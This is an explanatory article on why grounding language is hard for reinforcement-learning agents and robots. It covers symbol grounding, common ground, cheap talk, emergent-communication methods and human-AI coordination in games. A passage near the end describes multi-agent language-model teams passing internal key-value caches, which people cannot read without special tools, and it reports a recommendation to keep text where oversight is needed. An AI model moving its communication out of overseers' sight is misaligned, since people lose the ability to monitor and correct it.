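# The grounding problem in language-driven robots and agents: why talking with reinforcement-learning agents has been hard

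## What grounding means for an agent that learns by reward

In robotics and artificial intelligence, grounding is the connection between language and the world it refers to. Robots need it because people give instructions in words, but robots work with sensor readings and motor commands. Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Bring me the red mug from the sink." The robot can get this wrong in at least five ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

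Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robots That Use Language* that a robot told to "Pick up the cup" must match the word "cup" to some pattern in its noisy, unlabelled camera data. Longer phrases combine several such problems. For "the orange mug on the left", the robot needs a colour classifier, an object recogniser and some way of working out where objects are relative to one another.

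The agent also has to know which movements count as bringing. Picking up a cup takes a plan that ends in a stable grasp and a lift, and bringing it adds a walk to the sink and a handover. Instructions vary in their level of detail too. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that an instruction can name a long skill ("make coffee"), a step on the way ("go to the kitchen") or a single motor command ("close the gripper"), and that each needs a different interface between language and control.

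The robot must also be able to carry out the instruction. The mug may sit under a stack of plates, or the gripper may be too wide for the handle. Roboticists use the word affordance for what a given robot can do with the objects in front of it now, and some systems score how feasible each possible skill is before choosing one.

The speaker also leaves a lot out. Tellex and colleagues note that if the cup holds water, the robot should lift it without spilling, even if nobody mentioned the water. Whoever asked for the red mug probably means the one in this sink, wants it soon, and does not want the robot to break a plate on the way.

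Finally, the robot may need to reply. Tellex and colleagues give the example of a robot that answers a request with "This red block?" If there are two red mugs in the sink, a question like that is the robot's best option, and if there are none, it should say so. A robot can understand commands without being able to produce sentences.

### Learning by reward

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour by trial and error instead of having it written by hand. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

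A small example is BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it in which the agent has six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

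where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35, so the agent does better by taking the short way round.

Language does not appear in that sum. The policy π(a | o) gives the probability that the agent picks action a after observation o. The agent receives an instruction only if someone adds it as another input, g, so that the policy becomes π(a | o, g) and the reward also depends on g. Without g, the agent gains nothing by connecting the word "red" with red things. It could fetch red mugs perfectly, and its network could contain an excellent detector of red mugs, without either being linked to any English word. This is the root of the difficulty in talking to such agents. Their best-known successes did not expose the problem because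 the tasks required no English. Tayal and colleagues list Atari games, Go, the layout of computer chips and the control of complex physical systems. In each case, engineers formalised the environment and wrote a reward for that task alone.

Two more terms matter when agents work together. Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the situation; a robot in the hall cannot see the sink. When two agents each see a different part, a message from one can help the other a lot. Self-play is training in which an agent's partners are copies of itself or agents trained along with it. No human has to take part in the millions of training rounds, and the resulting agents work extremely well with one another, but they may not work well with anyone else. According to *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), agents trained naively in self-play develop arbitrary private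 languages that humans cannot understand. Even the same model cannot understand them after a second training run that differs only in its random starting point.

A language model is a neural network that learns how words go together by predicting the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. A vision-language model also takes images as input and learns which pictures and descriptions belong together. Unlike reinforcement learning, neither kind of training lets the model act and see what happens. People have long disputed whether such training gives words any meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad framed the dispute by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary.

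### Three senses of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several different things, often without saying which. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses and rightly criticize the literature for conflating them. A word can connect to a thing in the world, to a sensory or motor representation inside the system, to other words, to a partner's understanding of the same word, or to an entry in a database. Three of these senses matter most for a robot that people talk to.

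Symbol grounding is the link between a word and the things, perceptions or actions it stands for. Following Harnad, *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a mapping from words to "sensorimotor substrates in the physical world". A colour classifier wired to a camera has a modest form of it, because it outputs "red" when the camera is pointed at a red mug. But the classifier can't predict what happens if the mug tips over, controls nothing, and shares no knowledge with anyone. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that linking a word to an inner image doesn't link it to the mug unless something also ties the image to the world. A robot that fetches things needs both links, so "symbol grounding" covers both here.

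Common ground is what two speakers both know and know that they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares conversation to a piano duet. The players must choose the same Mozart piece and match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo, and they cannot start without a great deal of shared knowledge, belief and assumption. Ordinary sentences constantly depend on common ground. For example, "She did it" tells a listener very little unless the speakers have already settled who "she" is and what "it" was (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Common Ground in Pragmatics*).

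The psychologist Herbert Clark held that common ground needs a basis, some state of affairs that is open to both people, makes it plain that it is open to both, and points to the fact in question. This requirement avoids the endless regress that the phrase "know that they share" seems to create (I know, you know that I know, I know that you know that I know, and so on). If the speaker and the robot stand side by side at the sink, the sight of the mug is such a basis. If the robot sees the mug only through a ceiling camera that the speaker has never heard of, both may know that the mug is there, but its presence isn't common ground.

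People add to common ground as they talk. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) gives the example of two people discussing a wall they both know near a train station. One remarks that the picture on it is street art, the other accepts this, and it becomes part of their common ground. Clark's name for this exchange, one person's presentation and the other's acceptance, is also "grounding", which accounts for much of the confusion over the word. The two people need to understand each other only well enough for what they are doing.

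Pretence shows that people can share common ground without it matching the world. Two people making up a story can agree that a dragon lives under the bridge, and each can rely on that from then on, though there is no dragon to see or touch. Their agreement doesn't help them predict what is really under the bridge.

Functional grounding is using words in a way that correctly predicts and controls what happens in an environment. The term comes from Carta and colleagues, whose agent is the clearest case of functional grounding without other kinds. The agent is a language model that reads the goal and a description of its surroundings as text, assigns a probability to each of six commands, and is updated using the reward it earns. With practice, it learns to use the words in ways that fit how its grid environment behaves. But it encounters "red ball" only as text, so it could not act if a camera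 image replaced the descriptions. The simulator supplies the link between "go forward" and the action. The agent also has no conversational partner, so the question of common ground does not arise.

Fluency does not automatically give a language model functional grounding. Carta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, in which language models trained to imitate expert play did worse than a much smaller network trained from scratch by reward.

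*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) argues that the idea of building common ground with a partner already includes what language engineers mean by grounding, which is linking text to images or databases. The colour classifier is evidence against this, since it needs no partner to connect "red" with a pattern of light. In use, though, the two kinds of grounding do depend on each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that the same word can connect to the world differently for different speakers. The classifier may label a mug orange when its owner calls it red, and then someone has to ask what the owner means. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) lists the two as separate problems for robots, and judges that language models often lack both a live connection to their surroundings and any way to maintain common ground over time.

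Skill at a task does not by itself give an agent common ground with a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave two language models incomplete copies of the same maze and had them agree on a route by exchanging text. Before they could discuss a move, they had to settle what coordinates such as (1,2) referred to. Models that solved mazes well alone often did much worse in pairs. When OpenAI's o3 spoke first to the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77; when the weaker model spoke first, they scored 0.62. In one exchange that the weaker model opened, o3 partly copied its partner's format and stopped trying to share the whole map. The size of the gap comes from 2025 models in a toy setting and may not be current, but the distinction between solving a problem and establishing shared terms for it does not depend on the models.

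### The claim under test

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people played a real-time burger-making game with an agent driven by a language model. The agent could send messages such as "I will make the next BeefBurger." The paper makes the strong claim that earlier reinforcement-learning agents could coordinate with their partners only through non-verbal signals or shared parameters. It cites SayCan, a robot that used a language model to plan, and CICERO, which negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy, as attempts to use language that still faced the grounding problem.

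Parameter sharing means training one network and giving every agent a copy. Non-verbal signals are movements that a partner can read. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), agents that could see each other's gaze learned to point by looking at a landmark. When they couldn't see gaze, the agent that knew the goal led its partner by walking there. When the partner could neither see nor hear, the agent pushed it there.

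*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), one of the works cited in support of the claim, does little to establish it. It studied how people respond when an artificial teammate explains its intentions, and found that their trust and acceptance did not seem to correspond to how well the team performed. This is a good reason to want agents that talk, but it is not evidence about what earlier agents could do.

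The claim that these agents are non-verbal is literally false, even for agents trained in self-play, which it describes best. The 2017 agents could also utter symbols, and they turned to pointing and pushing after the experimenters disabled that ability. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (2024) names several earlier systems that learned their own messages through reward. Such agents lacked human words. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes most earlier work on communication between learning agents as the study of codes that the agents invent, which are often inefficient and unreadable to people. The claim is much easier to defend if "non-verbal" means "without human language".

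There are exceptions. Instruction-following agents receive a sentence along with their observation and earn reward for carrying it out; Carta and colleagues cite examples from 2017 onwards. In *Yes, this Way!* (2023), the follower also hears a teacher's comments while it acts. The comments carry no reward, so the follower has to learn that they are useful. Agents with scripted talk are another exception. Programmers write the sentences and the rules for sending them, so a human partner gets good English that the programmers have grounded. This method is older than modern reinforcement learning. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world because Winograd had tied "red" and "block" to features of that world by hand.

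Learning by reward to use ordinary words with a partner is a harder test of grounding, because the words have to help with the task. *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language* (2021) successfully trained one agent to guide another through a maze in English words, though the vocabulary was limited and messages went in only one direction. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory* (2026) still describes reinforcement-learning agents as typically unable to understand and act on unconstrained natural language. That description allows for exceptions and for agents that can handle constrained language.

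## Why a message channel is hard to learn, and what parameter sharing does

Most reinforcement-learning agents can only move, so researchers who want them to communicate add a message channel, an extra output that is often a single bit or one symbol from a short list. Other agents can observe the message, but it has no direct effect on the world or the reward. Each agent must discover by trial and error that the channel is worth using, and agents often fail to do so even when they all receive the same reward.

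### Talk that costs nothing

Economists had a theory of such channels decades before anyone attached one to a neural network. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calls these messages cheap talk and defines them as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Sending a message does not reduce the sender's payoff, and the sender need not do what it announced and may report things that the listener cannot check. A robot that signals "I'll take the left door" over such a channel can turn right without penalty.

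In the classic model, a sender has better information than a receiver, whose action determines the outcome for both. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. For example, an adviser who knows a number between 0 and 100 might reveal only whether it is above 30.

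There is also always an equilibrium in which talk carries no information, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, calls the "babbling equilibrium". If the listener ignores every message, the sender loses nothing by sending noise, and if the sender sends noise, the listener is right to ignore it. This holds even when the two have identical interests. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible.

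An untrained sender picks symbols more or less at random, and an untrained receiver has no reason to respond to them.

### Two agents and one bit

A small example shows why they get stuck. It comes from an appendix to the paper that introduced the best-known methods for learning to communicate, by Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent 1 sees a random digit s₁, which is 0 or 1, and agent 2 sees another, s₂. Agent 1 sends one bit. Agent 2 then picks an action a₂, which can also be numbered 0 or 1, and the reward is

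r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

The reward is +1 if the three numbers add up to an even number and −1 if they add up to an odd one.

| s₁ | s₂ | Reward if a₂ = 0 | Reward if a₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The agents can earn +1 every time with a simple strategy. Agent 1 sends its digit, and agent 2 picks 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ.

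But suppose the agents have no code yet, and agent 2 sees a 0. Action 0 earns +1 if agent 1's digit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Each happens half the time, so the average reward is zero. Action 1 also averages zero, and the same is true when agent 2 sees a 1.

Agent 1 is no better off. A reinforcement learner adjusts itself based on the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Agent 2 acts at random, so when agent 1 sees a 0 and sends a 1, the reward is +1 or −1 equally often. Agent 1 expects zero and gets zero on average, so its average error is zero. The same is true for every other combination of what it sees and what it sends, so training favours no message.

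Starting agent 2 with a habit, such as always playing its own digit, doesn't help. Agent 1 then earns +1 when s₁ is 0 and −1 when s₁ is 1, whichever bit it sends. Agent 1 can learn what to send only if agent 2 already responds to the bit, and agent 2 can learn to respond only if the bit already depends on agent 1's digit.

Chance can break the deadlock, but slowly. If agent 1 happens to send its own digit 55% of the time, a receiver that treats the bit as the digit earns 0.1 per round on average. Since each reward is +1 or −1, it takes about 400 rounds for that average to be two standard errors above zero, and agent 1's behavior may change in the meantime. Foerster and colleagues also point out that if one agent sends a useful message and the other misreads it, training makes the sender less likely to send it again.

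### RIAL and the shared network

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning a code. The simpler one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent has a network with a memory, which estimates the total future reward that would follow each action and each message (the Q-value). The agent usually picks the highest-scoring option and occasionally tries a random one. The network scores actions and messages separately, so an agent with 10 actions and 16 messages needs 26 outputs instead of one for each of the 160 combinations. The method ran into the problem above, because the agents cannot tell from a bad reward whether the message was wrong or the partner misread it.

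Parameter sharing makes a message channel easier to learn. The agents use copies of one network, and each copy receives its agent's number along with that agent's own observations, so the copies can behave differently. There are far fewer parameters to learn, and every agent's experience trains the same network. Sharing also helps the agents settle on a code, because four separate networks would each have to arrive at the same reading of a bit. After training, each copy runs by itself and sends information only through the channel.

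Parameter sharing gives agents agreement on what a message means, which people get from common ground, but the agents still need to send messages. Two copies of a network have the same trained parameters, but neither has access to what the other currently sees. A copy in the hall has the same rule for fetching mugs as a copy at the sink, but it cannot tell whether the mug is at the sink unless the other copy sends a message. Zhang and colleagues' claim that earlier agents coordinated through "shared parameters" can therefore give the mistaken impression that the parameters are themselves a way of communicating.

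### DIAL: learning through the partner's network

The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the agents' networks during training. The sender's network passes a real number, instead of a bit, directly into the receiver's network. The receiver estimates the reward for its action, and training calculates how a slight change in each number would have reduced the error in that estimate. This calculation, called a gradient, continues back through the channel into the sender's network, so the sender is corrected towards a higher or lower number.

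The two-agent game shows why this works where RIAL stalls. Suppose agent 2 sees a 0 and picks action 1, and its untrained network happens to give that action a slightly higher value when the incoming number is larger.

- If agent 1's digit is 1, the reward is +1. Agent 2's estimate was too low, and a higher message would have brought it closer, so the gradient raises the message for digit 1.
- If agent 1's digit is 0, the reward is −1. The estimate was too high, so the gradient lowers the message for digit 0.

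The messages for the two digits move apart. Other combinations of s₂ and a₂ also shift them, but unless all these shifts cancel exactly, the sender ends up with a different message for each digit, and the receiver can learn from the difference.

The agents still have to send bits after training. Foerster and colleagues therefore added random noise to the number during training and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1. In use, the system sends a 1 if the number is above zero and a 0 otherwise. Without noise, a sender could encode several bits in one real number, and rounding would destroy them. With enough noise, only widely separated values can be told apart, so the network learns to use two extremes. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. In one test with little noise, the sender had a single bit to convey a digit from 0 to 9, which takes four bits. It learned to encode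 extra information in the real number, and performance after rounding was only about 0.7 of its level in training.

### The riddle of the prisoners and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues tried both methods on a version of an old riddle. Each day a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees how the last visitor left the switch and may change it. The switch is the prisoners' only communication channel, and it holds one bit. On any day, the prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there. The team gets +1 if this is true and −1 if it is false.

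With three agents and six days, all four versions (RIAL and DIAL, each with and without a shared network) found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with sharing found one much faster than RIAL. A decision tree extracted from the trained DIAL agents shows that, from the third day on, they use the switch position to show the visitor whether one or two prisoners have been in the room so far.

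With four agents and ten days, DIAL with parameter sharing did best. Sharing is not strictly necessary for learning a code, but at this size RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents with no channel.

The number of possible strategies gives some idea of the difficulty. On any day an agent is outside the room, in it with the switch on, or in it with the switch off. After t days it has had one of 3ᵗ possible histories, and for each there are 4 combinations of action and message. Multiplying over ten days gives each agent 4^((3¹¹ − 3)/2), or 4^88572, possible strategies. Foerster and colleagues give this as the total for four agents, but it is the count for one. By their formula, the team of four has 4^354288 joint strategies, a number with more than 213,000 digits.

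Two further games used images of handwritten digits. In one, each agent saw a digit in red or green and could send a single bit. The pair had to agree on whether the bit stood for the colour or for odd and even, and using it for odd and even earned a higher reward. In the other, each agent had to guess its partner's digit after exchanging four bits, one per step. DIAL did much better than RIAL on both games. On the guessing game, RIAL did not learn at all, while the DIAL agents invented a binary code for the ten digits. Sharing parameters was crucial to reaching the best code.

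Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, took the idea of joined networks further with a system called CommNet. All its agents use the same weights, and at each communication step every agent receives the average of the others' internal vectors (lists of numbers):

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

where J is the number of agents and hₖ is the internal state of agent k. CommNet does not round the messages to bits, even in use. In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different lever out of five, knowing only their own identity number. Trained by reward, CommNet agents pulled 94% as many distinct levers as possible. Agents without communication managed 59%, which is less than the 67% that pulling levers at random would give. Sukhbaatar and colleagues remark that in a fully cooperative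 team there is no difference between agents with their own controllers and "pieces of a larger model controlling all agents". That is a good description of CommNet, and it leaves no obvious place for a person.

### Channels that nobody uses

Even when messages look meaningful, the partner may be ignoring them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates two properties, both needed for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls even positive listening "a relatively weak demand", since a listener can react to a message and still misunderstand it.

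Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both players saw a new table of payoffs each round and could exchange symbols before acting. They measured how well an agent's symbol predicted its own next action. The score for the smallest games was 0.202, well above what random messages would give, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. They then trained new agents but replaced each message with a random symbol before the partner saw it. The messages could no longer help either player, but the score was still 0.198.

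The network's design caused this. The layers that chose the action also helped produce the message, and they sorted situations by which action to take, so messages correlated with actions by accident. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers gained little from the messages anyway, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoff table.

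To test whether an agent is listening, an experimenter has to change the message it receives, hold everything else fixed, and see whether its action changes. In 89% of the smallest games, and in nearly all of the largest, changing the message had virtually no effect. This test matters for anyone trying to interpret agents' messages by watching which symbols go with which actions, because many of those symbols may not affect what any agent does.

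Agents have a further reason to ignore a channel when their interests differ. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The agents could exchange non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols.

| Fraction of the best possible joint reward | With symbols | With no channel |
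|---|---|---|
| Each agent rewarded for its own share | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Both agents rewarded for the total | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The selfish agents gained nothing from the channel and mostly repeated a single symbol. When the agents shared the reward, one of them used the symbols to convey its private values. A classifier could recover those values from the messages 81% of the time, compared with 25% for the selfish agents and 20% by chance. The selfish agents did learn to bargain when they could see each other's binding offers. These results match the economists' prediction, but the agents had no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play, with a chance to punish liars, would make talk more useful to selfish agents.

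Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get self-interested agents to talk. In their games, agents collect apples that run out unless the group cooperates. They paid a sender extra whenever its message changed what another agent was about to do. The bonus for message m is

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

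where p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of listener j's next actions after hearing m in situation sⱼ, p(aⱼ | sⱼ) gives them averaged over the messages that could have been sent, and D measures how far apart the two are. Listeners got no bonus for listening, so a sender could earn it only by sending something worth acting on.

Agents trained this way learned faster and collected more apples than agents whose messages earned only the ordinary reward, which hardly coordinated through messages. In one game, the best setting trained the message output on the bonus alone. Listeners still responded selectively, with a sender's influence rising above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. The agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn more, which suggests that the messages helped them. However, computing the bonus required access to the listener's network. Jaques and colleagues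 later had each agent learn to predict the others instead, but they tested this on visible actions and not on messages.

### Why a person cannot simply join in

A person who wanted to take the place of one agent in a team that learned to communicate like this would face obstacles starting in training. DIAL and CommNet pass gradients through the partner's network, and a human partner has no such network. Parameter sharing is also impossible, because a person cannot run a copy of the agent's weights. That leaves RIAL with separate learners, which failed on the four-agent riddle. Even the three-agent riddle, which needs only one bit, took up to 5,000 episodes, or more than 80 hours at a minute each.

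The person could join after training instead, but they wouldn't know what the messages mean. In the two-agent game, a sender that always sends the opposite of its digit earns the same reward as one that sends the digit itself, provided that the receiver reverses it. The code the agents settled on is stored only in their weights, and the person couldn't work it out from what they already know.

The agents also learn to communicate only with the partners they trained with. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with ten partners, five of which shared its reward, and compared how often each of those five pairs used particular sequences of symbols. The correlations between pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, so even pairs with an agent in common used symbols differently.

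Finally, agents like these usually stop learning when training ends. A frozen network with a one-bit channel can't rephrase a misunderstood message or settle on a new term with its partner, as a person could. The human partner has to do all the adapting, with no sign of whether the agents have understood.

These obstacles would remain even if the agents were better at their task. The argument applies to agents that learned their messages from reward alone, not to agents that learned words from people or agents that people can understand by watching how they move.

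### Could people just learn the code?

A person could learn a small code. In the three-agent riddle, anyone could memorise that one switch position means "one prisoner has been here" and the other means "two have", and then play as one of the agents. Someone with patience could learn the binary code for the digits. A person who learned either code would really be communicating with the agents, and would not need access to their weights once they knew the code.

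Learning a trained team's code takes a lot of work. Foerster and colleagues had to sample 1,000 episodes to extract one team's code, and a second training run may produce another. Lowe and colleagues' results show that a symbol's apparent meaning also has to be tested by intervention. CommNet's messages are even harder to interpret because they are averages of vectors with dozens of numbers or more. A person who learns a code can use it only for its one task, and can say only what it covers. The prisoners' switch can be used to report how many prisoners have visited, but not to say "the bulb is broken" or "wait, I made a mistake".

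### Copies of one language model talk in text

Language models provide a stronger objection. Many systems now run several copies of the same language model as a team, with one copy planning and another checking, for example. The copies have identical parameters, yet they write to each other in English. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) call natural language the default medium in these systems. People can read and supervise it, but Zhou and colleagues consider it a poor fit for the vectors in which the models compute.

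So parameter sharing by itself does not leave agents without words. Copies of a language model share the words that the model learned from human text before it had partners, whereas the agents in the switch riddle started with random weights and a single bit with no agreed meaning. Using English largely removes one of the obstacles above, the lack of public meaning, but the words may still not connect to anything a robot sees or does.

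Recent work has begun to have agents communicate without words again. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran teams in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver were all the same language model. As a language model reads, each layer stores numbers for every piece of text, called the key-value cache, which the model uses later. Each agent passed its cache to the next instead of writing a message, and only the solver wrote text. Compared with single models and teams that exchanged text, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens (words or pieces of words). It needed no additional training.

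*KVMARK* (2026) explains that when all agents share one architecture, the cache of one has the right dimensions for the next, so the next agent can use it directly. Models of different designs need an extra step, such as the method in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which transforms one model's cache and fuses it with another's. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveyed eighteen methods of this kind. Methods that feed one model's internal state into another need access to both models' internals, and people cannot read the messages without special tools. Liu recommends vectors for intermediate steps between closely linked agents, and text where people must oversee the system or different organisations' systems must work together.

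Liu estimates that one token of text carries about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. But the receiver may not use that capacity. Lowe and colleagues studied this question in much simpler agents, and Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested it on Zou and colleagues' method. They replaced the vector message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the genuine message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message, and the message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33. For a larger model, the gains were 10 and 8.13 points. The tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain, but much of the benefit seems to have come from something other than the message's information about the problem.

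A person working with such a team can still talk to the solver, which writes its answer in words. But, much as in CommNet, the person cannot join the exchanges between the other agents without a matching network.

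## Signals carried by actions, and the conventions behind them

A person who can't read a team's messages can still watch what its members do. If a robot walks to the sink, anyone can see where it is going. Many early agents helped one another through cues like this. People understand some of these signals at once, but others depend on habits that the agents developed together in training, which a new partner has no way of knowing.

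### Pointing, leading and pushing

For *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel built a flat simulated world in which agents move among coloured landmarks. An agent may hold a private goal for another agent, such as having the blue agent go to the green landmark. All the agents share the reward, but the blue agent doesn't know the goal. At each step an agent can emit one of up to 20 symbols. Each agent sees the world rotated by its own random angle, so a symbol for "the top one" would be useless. The agents came to use symbols for colours and for actions such as going and looking.

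In tests, the trained agents earned an average reward of −0.392 with symbols and −0.920 without them, where closer to zero is better. Without symbols, they had no way to learn which landmark was the goal, so they went to the middle of all the landmarks. These agents couldn't see one another, so the comparison is between symbols and no communication at all. Pointing, leading and pushing appeared in a separate experiment without symbols, but the paper gives no scores for it, so we can't tell whether pointing works as well as a symbol.

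Movements have an initial advantage over symbols. A push moves the partner even if the partner has learned nothing. Pointing and leading need a partner that responds, but the signal already matches its meaning. An agent that learns "go where the other one is looking" can apply that rule to every landmark, while it has to learn the symbols for red and green separately. A symbol also has no effect until the partner reacts to it, which is why the two agents with one bit got stuck.

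Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment is weaker evidence about agents that learn separately. All their agents used the same policy, and training passed gradients through the whole simulated world, including the partner's response. Two robots learning by trial and error in different laboratories would have neither advantage.

### What a movement cannot say

People can often communicate without a shared language. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, imagine a customer who wants strawberries but shares no words with the shopkeeper. The customer waves a red hat for the strawberries, holds up one finger for one basket, and points at the paper bag. Each gesture works because it resembles what the customer wants or points to it.

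Gestures like these get less useful as the subject gets farther away in space or time. A robot can point at a mug on the table but not at one in a closed dishwasher two rooms away. The red hat would still work for strawberries in the back room if the shopkeeper knows they are there. No gesture would tell a stranger that you mean "the mug I broke last week".

A robot can express negation about nearby things by blocking a doorway or pushing the wrong mug aside, and the person watching will probably understand. To convey that there is no milk, it would have to open the fridge and show the empty shelf.

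Conditions are harder to convey through actions. "If the soup boils over, turn off the left ring" is about something that hasn't happened and may never happen. If the robot acts it out, the person may think the soup is boiling over now.

People's movements reveal their plans only one step at a time. Someone who picks up a plate is probably about to serve food, but an observer can't tell from this whether they will then wash up or leave the kitchen.

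Two partners can get around these limits by giving an action an extra meaning. They might agree that knocking twice means "there is nothing left in here", a negative statement about things nobody can see. But the knock no longer resembles its meaning, so only someone who knows the agreement can understand it.

### Equally good codes

Such an agreement is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners use it. Ma and colleagues give the example of driving. Americans drive on the right and Japanese drivers on the left, and either side works equally well as long as everyone nearby uses the same one.

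In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) designed a small game called Say-Select to show what this means for a learning agent. Five numbered balls lie in front of Alice and Bob. Some are worth +1 and the rest −1, but only Alice can see the values. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or quits. Each ball Bob takes goes back on the table, now worth −1. The game continues until Bob quits.

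Most people would quickly find the same solution. Bob takes the ball that Alice names, and if she says the same number twice in a row, he quits. The repeat can mean "quit" because a ball is worth −1 once Bob has taken it, so Alice has no other reason to name it again.

Now suppose Alice and Bob use a shifted code, in which each number stands for the next ball along and 5 stands for ball 1. If balls 1 and 5 are the good ones, the two codes go like this:

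| Good balls left | Alice says (obvious code) | Alice says (shifted code) | Bob's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 5 | takes ball 1, +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | takes ball 5, +1 |
| none | 5 | 4 | quits |

Both pairs earn 2 points, the most possible. There are 120 ways to pair five numbers with five balls, and all of them allow a perfect score. In the codes that agents learned from reward alone, Bob's choice depended in an irregular way on the last two numbers he had heard. Two training runs produced different codes of this kind, both optimal.

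Problems arise when a person who uses the obvious code plays with a Bob who uses the shifted one. The person says 1, and Bob takes ball 2 and loses a point. The person says 5, and Bob takes ball 1 and wins the point back. Ball 5 is still there, so the person says 5 again, and Bob quits. The pair ends on 0, although each played a perfect strategy.

### Strangers in a kitchen

Overcooked is a video game about cooking together under time pressure. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, made a simple version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The players can't send messages, so they coordinate entirely by moving around.

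The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some within a population of other agents, and some with a simulated human partner. The simulated partner was a network that imitated recordings of people playing in pairs (about 16 games for each kitchen). The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent.

The agents trained with the simulated human scored significantly better than both other kinds (p = 0.01 against self-play, p < 0.01 against the population). They were ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The simulated human was a crude copy, and a poor one in two kitchens, so the result is stronger evidence that self-play prepares agents badly for people than that the simulation was good.

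In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller than in tests with simulated humans.

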